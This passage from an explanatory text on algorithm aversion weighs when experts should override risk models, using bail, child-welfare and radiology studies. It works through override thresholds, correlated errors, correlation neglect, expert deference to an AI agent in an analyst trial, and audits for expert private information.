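Albright explains the change with a model of what each decision costs the judge. Let m be the chance of misconduct if the judge does not require money, and B the blame she then expects. Let d be the chance that the defendant stays in jail if she does require money, and J the cost to her of jailing him. She requires money when

m × B > d × J.

For example, if m is 15%, B is 4, d is 50% and J is 1, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.5, so she sets money bail. If an official recommendation to be lenient reduces B to 3, the left side falls to 0.45 and she releases him without money bail, even though her estimate of the risk has not changed.

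This is especially plausible because release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. The judges surely already knew that these defendants were low-risk, so they can hardly have learned anything about the danger from the recommendation.

Fear of blame fits Albright's results, but so do other explanations, because Albright observed judges' decisions and not their motives. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because they now had to give a reason for departing from it, although a couple of words were enough.

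If the explanation is right, blame leads judges to make too many harsh overrides, because only mistaken releases come to light. Even after the law, judges required money from roughly half of the defendants for whom it recommended leniency. Fear of blame can also make people follow a recommendation they believe is wrong, so few overrides don't prove that judges trust the model.

### Which reasons concern accuracy?

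*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists five main causes of aversion, which are the first five rows of the table. The last two rows come from the Kentucky and public defender studies. Some of these reasons amount to a claim that the expert will predict better, but others would remain even if everyone agreed the model was more accurate.

| Reason for not using the model | Does it concern accuracy? | When it is a good reason |
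|---|---|---|
| Experts know things the model does not | Yes | The extra facts predict the outcome and the expert weighs them well |
| The user doesn't understand why models predict well | Yes | Nobody has tested the model on similar cases |
| The model's errors seem less forgivable than a person's | Yes | An error reveals a fault that affects the present case |
| The user wants to stay in control | No | The decision mainly affects the user |
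| Judgement by an algorithm seems morally wrong | No | The person affected has a claim to a human decision |
| The user fears blame | No | Rarely, because someone else bears the harm |
| Using the model takes time and effort | No | Better predictions would change little |

Sunstein and Gaffe point out that aversion to an algorithm looks like a serious mistake when the algorithm is known to predict better than people, may or may not be one when nobody knows which predicts better, and seems right when people predict better. Their point applies to the first three rows, where evidence about performance should settle whether the aversion is justified. An expert who says she knows more than the model should be willing to let someone check whether her overrides turn out well.

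Evidence about accuracy cannot settle whether the other four reasons are good ones, but some are stronger than others. People who plan their own holidays without an algorithm may enjoy the planning enough to make up for a worse trip. A judge may enjoy using her discretion too, but her enjoyment does not help a defendant who goes to jail because she used it. A defendant's wish to explain himself to a person deserves more respect, though the court can give him a hearing without letting the judge ignore the risk score.

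As with the caseworkers in Douglas County, the reasons people give may not be their real ones. One way to find out is to show people how well the algorithm performs and see whether they change their minds. *In Praise of Computation* reports that many people became more favourable to the algorithm once they learned something about it, but many others did not. The others may have doubted the information or objected for reasons other than accuracy.

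## How to weigh an expert's errors against a model's

An expert can accept that a risk model generally predicts better than she does and still disagree with it about the case in front of her. How sure she must be before she overrides it depends on how bad it would be to override it wrongly compared with following it wrongly.

### When an override pays

Let q be the chance that the model's recommendation is wrong, given everything the expert knows, including the score. Let M be the harm if she follows a wrong recommendation, and E the harm if she overrides a right one. On average, following the model costs q × M and overriding it costs (1 − q) × E. An override therefore pays when

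q × M > (1 − q) × E, which is the same as q > E / (M + E).

If overriding the model when it is right is as bad as following it when it is wrong, an expert is justified in overriding it only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Over many cases, the model must then be wrong in more than half of those she overrides.

Now suppose that a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A judge who jails someone the model would release risks only a false alarm, so E is 1 and M is 9, and the override does more good than harm if q is above one in ten. Say she jails 100 such people, and 12 of them would have got into trouble. She has prevented 12 missed dangers, which are as bad as 108 false alarms, and caused 88 false alarms. If only 8 would have got into trouble, she has prevented harm equal to 72 false alarms and caused 92.

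With the same weights on each error, it is much harder to justify overriding the model to be lenient. A judge must be more than 90% sure that someone is harmless to release him against the model's recommendation of jail.

Lenient overrides are easy to check because their outcomes are on record. In the mid-Atlantic city, 29% of the defendants who were free despite a recommendation to detain got into trouble. As a group, these releases did more good than harm only if a missed danger is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm (71 ÷ 29). Some individual releases may have been right even if a missed danger is much worse than that.

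M should include only harm that the other decision would prevent, so it is close to zero for a child whom another investigation would not protect.

### Counting the costs twice

Many tools use a cutoff to turn a score into a recommendation, and the cutoff may already reflect how bad each kind of error is. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right cutoff is a 10% risk, and a tool built on that principle recommends release only below 10%. A recommendation to release is wrong when the defendant would get into trouble, so the judge's one-in-ten test sets the same threshold as the tool's cutoff. She should override the recommendation only if something beyond the score raises her own estimate of the risk above 10%.

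If a judge knows nothing that the model doesn't, it is a mistake for her to override a recommendation to release a defendant with a 6% risk because missed dangers are far worse than false alarms. The recommendation already counts each missed danger as nine false alarms, so she would be applying that weight twice. Jailing 100 such defendants would prevent 6 missed dangers, equivalent to 54 false alarms, but would cause 94 false alarms.

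A judge may instead disagree with the tradeoff used to set the cutoff. In Dane County, for example, the formula behind the recommendation includes how much misconduct the county will tolerate. A judge who would tolerate less disagrees with the county's policy rather than the prediction, and the consistent remedy is to move the cutoff for everyone. To know which kind of disagreement she has, she needs the agency to tell her what tradeoff it used.

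Bayes' rule shows how strong her private information must be. A 5% risk means odds of 1 to 19, and a 10% cutoff means odds of 1 to 9. To push the risk past the cutoff, a new fact must multiply the odds by more than 19/9, so among defendants with that score, it must be more than about 2.1 times as common in those who get into trouble as in those who don't. For a defendant with a 1% risk, it must be more than 11 times as common. Few facts are that informative, which is one reason to expect good overrides to be rare at extreme scores.

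The comparison has to be among people with the same score. A long criminal record may be far more common among people who get into trouble, but it is no reason to depart from the score if the model has already used it.

### The same average error, different harm

Measures such as mean squared error (squared bias plus squared noise) do not show whether errors are scattered or happen all at once. Experts' errors are partly independent of one another, while a model that many offices share repeats the same error in all of them.

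Suppose twenty child-welfare offices together receive reports on 1,000 children in danger each year. If workers independently miss one child in ten, they miss about 100 a year, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. A model shared by all the offices misses 50 in a normal year, but one year in ten a database fault makes it miss 550. Its average is also 100 (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 550). If the hospitals and schools that might notice the missed children can cope with 150 but not with 550, the model does more harm than the workers despite having the same average error.

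A second opinion helps more when errors are independent. If two workers each miss one child in ten, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one child in a hundred. Running the same model again catches none of the children it missed the first time.

On the other hand, one repair can fix a shared model everywhere, while no single repair would do the same for the staff of twenty offices. If an audit finds the fault halfway through the bad year, the model misses 300 children that year instead of 550, and its long-run average falls to 75. But this advantage depends on someone checking the model. The fault in Allegheny County lasted about a year and a half.

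Experts' errors are never fully independent either. Emergency doctors as a group gave too much weight to chest pain, so a second doctor with the same training could easily overlook a patient the first one missed.

### What a combination needs

An expert and a model can correct each other only where their errors fall on different cases. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive conditions for the final decisions to be more accurate than either alone. For each case they ask whether the expert was right on her own, whether the model was right, and whether the final decision was right. If the expert never departs from an answer that both gave, the conditions reduce to two:

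- To beat the model, she must rightly reject its advice more often than she wrongly rejects it.
- To beat her own unaided judgement, she must rightly give way to the model more often than she wrongly gives way.

In an invented example, the expert is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the model in 850.

| | Errors mostly separate | Errors mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 780 |
| Only the model right | 150 | 70 |
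| Only the expert right | 100 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 130 |
| Most that a combination could get right | 950 | 870 |

Suppose the errors are mostly separate, and the expert accepts the model's advice in 110 of the 150 cases where only the model is right and rejects it in 60 of the 100 where only she is right. The final decisions are then right in 870 cases, more than either she or the model would get right alone. If she accepted the advice in only 80 of the 150 cases, the total would be 840, fewer than the model would get right alone.

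Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven clinical case studies. They found what they call a dominance trap, in which a model's large advantage makes the expert less willing to correct it, so combining the two adds nothing. They also found that the combination could outperform both the expert and the model, even when experts sometimes followed bad advice, provided that the expert's errors and the model's were not closely related.

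Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, as Guo and Spiess (2026) report in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. This does not mean that AI advice made people worse, because an expert using a model can do better than the expert alone and still do worse than the model alone, as in the laboratory studies of risk scores described earlier.

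### Radiologists with and without an algorithm

A large experiment shows how combining an expert's judgement with a model's can fail even when each has something to add. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose patients from a pool of 324 old cases in Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and whether they saw an algorithm's probability for each condition. The algorithm, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image, so only the radiologists could draw on the clinical history.

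For each condition, the radiologists estimated a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Their answers imply that they typically regarded a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed condition. Under the override test, someone who weighs the two errors this way should act whenever the probability is above one in three.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists from another hospital as the right answer. An accurate diagnosis in this study is therefore one that agrees with the specialists. The main results held under several other definitions, including one that left out cases where the specialists' average was close to 50%.

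The algorithm had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the two would have reached 0.88. Clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the right answer on average. The algorithm's predictions did not significantly improve their accuracy on average, although the radiologists clearly paid attention to them, since their estimates moved 18% closer to the algorithm's and they took slightly longer.

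Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with the algorithm when it predicted that a condition was very unlikely, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. It also improved the judgements of radiologists who would have been unsure without it, and worsened the judgements of those who would have been confident that the condition was absent. Additional information can't harm a perfect reasoner in this way, because she can give it the weight it deserves.

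To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the estimates that radiologists gave for the same patient with and without the algorithm. They fitted the equation

log odds with advice = b × evidence from the algorithm + d × log odds without advice.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so each source of evidence can have its own weight, b for the algorithm's evidence and d for the radiologist's own. A perfect reasoner has b and d both equal to 1. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the algorithm's evidence automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

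Automation neglect makes advice less useful, but alone it can't make the advice harmful, because adjusting too little in the right direction is still an improvement. The harm came from the radiologists also treating the algorithm's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 60% because of a shadow on the X-ray, and the algorithm puts it at 30%. If she compares 30% with the usual 10%, the prediction looks like further evidence of disease. With the weights from the experiment, she would raise her estimate to about 67%. But the algorithm's prediction already takes the shadow into account. If it usually gives a much higher figure for X-rays that worry her this much, its 30% is a reason to lower her estimate. When the algorithm's prediction was between 20% and 60%,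 the radiologists in the experiment raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of the readings, the radiologists' estimates were further from the specialists' opinion with the algorithm than without it.

Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the best rule for using the algorithm's prediction to assign each case to the algorithm alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. For lung opacities, one of the two main conditions, the best rule involved a radiologist in 51% of cases when a missed condition was very harmful. In most of those cases, the radiologist decided without seeing the prediction. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, they would have seen the prediction far more often under the best rule.

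This is strong evidence that showing an expert a good prediction may achieve little, because the researchers chose at random who saw it and could observe each expert's beliefs. It is weaker evidence that experts and predictions should always be kept apart. The radiologists had seen only fifty example cases with the algorithm's output before they started, and 48% of them improved with its help. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues report that Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. If people can learn to judge their own accuracy, training might make it worthwhile to combine experts with predictions.

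### How correlation neglect does its damage

Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two opinions really are independent. One person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one result is known and it is positive, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both are positive, the chance is 83.1%.

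If the AI instead looks at the same test result as the doctor and always reaches the same conclusion, its positive result adds nothing, and the chance of illness stays at 6.5%. A doctor who thinks the AI has independently confirmed her conclusion will believe the chance is 83%. If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she should not treat anyone whose chance of illness is below 10%. But she will treat all the patients with this positive result, and more than nine in ten of them will be healthy.

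Most real cases lie between these extremes. Amin and colleagues imagine that the expert and the AI each see some of a large pool of equally informative clues. The overlap, λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's clues that the expert already has. They measure how good each side's information is by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, τ(H) that of the expert's clues and τ(A) that of the AI's. The mean squared errors are then

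- expert alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ(H));
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ(A));
- expert who uses the AI but ignores the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ(A)/T², where T = τ₀ + τ(H) + τ(A).

The second term in the last formula is the penalty for overlap. If the expert already knows less than half of the AI's clues, its advice always helps her. If she knows more than half, the advice helps only when τ(A) exceeds (τ₀ + τ(H)) × (2λ − 1), and a weaker AI makes her judgements worse.

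The table applies these formulas to an expert who already has two-thirds of the AI's clues, with τ₀ and τ(H) both set to 1.

| Precision of the AI | Expert alone | Expert with AI, ignoring overlap | AI alone | Expert with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.667 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.417 | 0.415 |

The expert ignores the overlap in the same way in every row, but the best arrangement changes. She should work alone when the AI is weak, use its advice when it is about as good as she is, and leave the decision to it when it is clearly better. If she allowed for the overlap, using the AI's advice would be best in every row, although by the last row she would add almost nothing.

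The model leaves out automation neglect, which the radiologists also showed, and nobody has yet measured the overlap in courts or hospitals. But it does explain why an AI system's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it will help an expert. A system whose accuracy has improved only on what the expert already knows may add very little.

Another approach is to point the expert to a few important details of each case instead of giving her a score. Guo and Spiess study algorithms that choose these details. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, errors were smaller with ten details chosen separately for each home than with all 43. It is not yet known whether real experts would benefit.

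### Following the machine too far

The radiologists gave the algorithm too little weight, but other experts rely too heavily on machines. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, described in Inside Precision Medicine, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. Wrong suggestions made even very experienced radiologists less accurate, though the effect was larger for less experienced ones.

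It matters whether a model's error is a false alarm or a false all-clear. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on an experiment by Taib and colleagues, who recorded where radiologists looked on mammograms. Only false suggestions changed how they searched the image. The radiologists coped fairly well when the AI flagged something harmless. The greater danger was a false all-clear, which could lead them to search less carefully. An expert who stops looking misses the information, unavailable to the model, that would have justified an override, and in cancer screening a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm.

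Reliance on a model can also grow with time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as one hospital system gradually introduced a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

That could mean the radiologists were learning or that they were becoming complacent. We can't tell which from agreement alone, because it doesn't show who was right in the rejected cases. Patients' mortality did not change while the number of scans rose by 16%, which is mildly reassuring. But this was not a randomized trial, and a few missed clots might not show up in overall mortality. Some radiologists still rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients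 differed greatly, at least one of these groups was probably using the wrong threshold.

### Fifty analysts and an agent with assigned opinions

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an October 2026 trial that measured deference on choices where neither the analyst nor the AI was wrong. Fifty professional analysts had about an hour to evaluate an advisory programme for farms run by an invented cooperative and recommend expanding or ending it. They worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. The evaluation involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, that each had two defensible answers.

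A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

In 86% of cases, the analysts chose the answer the agent favoured, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The agent's assigned opinions on the four choices were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

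*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) is a summary by Anthropic, which makes the agent and ran the trial. It describes the trial as a test of the assumption that experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an agent. The sample is small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as the German news site KIberblick reported in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Neither weakness easily explains a difference as large as that between 86% and 50%.

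The analysts had no evidence that the agent was wrong, so accepting its suggestions was not automation bias in the strict sense. Accepting a reasonable suggestion can be a sensible way to save time. The problem arises when many experts use the same agent. Fifty analysts working alone would probably have split on some of these choices, and a reader comparing their reports would have seen that the answer was uncertain. If all fifty consult an agent that gives them the same suggestion, most will agree, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

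The contrast with the radiologists may come from the form of the advice. The radiologists received only a probability, for a task they performed every day, while the analysts received arguments from an agent that was also doing much of the work. No study has compared the two forms of advice directly, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the contrast.

### Do the experts know anything extra?

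Before deciding how much discretion experts should have, an agency can test whether they have any useful private information at all. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that does not require the experts to be more accurate than the model. It works roughly as follows:

1. Find pairs of cases with the same, or nearly the same, recorded facts.
2. Swap the expert's predictions within randomly chosen pairs, and calculate how accurate the predictions would have been.
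3. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare the results with the expert's real accuracy.

An algorithm that uses only the recorded facts must treat two cases with identical records alike. If an expert's reasons for treating them differently are irrelevant, her predictions should be about as accurate when swapped between the two cases. If swapping makes them clearly less accurate, she must have known something that no algorithm could have learned from those facts.

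Suppose a doctor treats the two patients differently in 200 such pairs, and exactly one patient in each pair turns out to be seriously ill. If she were guessing, she would pick the right patient in about 100 pairs, give or take 7. If she picks the right one in 120, luck is a very unlikely explanation.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding which patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut to admit to hospital. They found evidence that the doctors used valuable information that a common risk score lacked. They concluded that experts may be worth involving even when an algorithm is far more accurate than they are.

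But they describe the test as checking a necessary condition for a useful combination, not a sufficient one. A doctor may know something that correctly raises a patient's risk from 2% to 4%, but this will not change the decision if the cutoff is 10%. She may also have good information but make harmful overrides because she combines it with moods or stereotypes. The title of *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) summarizes the problem. To find out whether overrides improve decisions, one still has to count how many occur where the model is wrong and weigh them by how serious those errors are.

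Amin and colleagues describe related later work in which Alur, Raghavan and Shah identified groups of cases that an algorithm cannot distinguish. Within such a group, an expert's judgement could improve predictions if the expert can distinguish the cases. An agency could let experts override the model in the groups where they have shown they can do this, and ask for stronger reasons elsewhere.

### When the model changes

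Any such result applies only to the model that was in use. The expert in the earlier example is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. When she used a model that was right in 850, she made 60 good overrides and 40 bad ones, which raised the number of correct decisions to 870. Now the agency installs a model that is right in 900 cases. She is as good as before, but there are now only 50 cases, down from 100, in which she is right and the model is wrong, and 150 in which the model is right and she is wrong.

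If she keeps her old habits, she makes 30 good overrides and still makes 40 bad ones. The final decisions are right in 890 cases, so her overrides now lower accuracy instead of raising it. The share of her overrides that correct a model error has fallen from 60% to 43%. If all errors are equally bad, that is below the threshold of one half. If all her overrides are towards caution and a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one in ten, and she should keep overriding because 43% is far above it.

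An update can also change which cases the model gets wrong. Amin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues showing that a more accurate system can make a team perform worse. A call screener who has learned that a tool underestimates the danger to babies will keep correcting for this after a new version fixes it, and may not notice that the new version underestimates the danger to teenagers.

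New data can remove an expert's advantage. If radiology software starts reading the clinical history, the history is no longer private information, and a radiologist who adjusts the prediction for it will count it twice. A new sensor or a link to another agency's records would have the same effect. An expert can also gain an advantage if a court stops recording a fact that the model used.

Test scores for the new model cannot replace a new comparison of its errors with the experts'. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that, in general, a fixed rule based only on the overall accuracy of the expert and the model cannot guarantee a better result than both. An agency also needs to know which cases each gets wrong. It can find out by having experts record their own estimates before they see the model's score, for at least a random sample of cases, and by repeating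 this after every major update.
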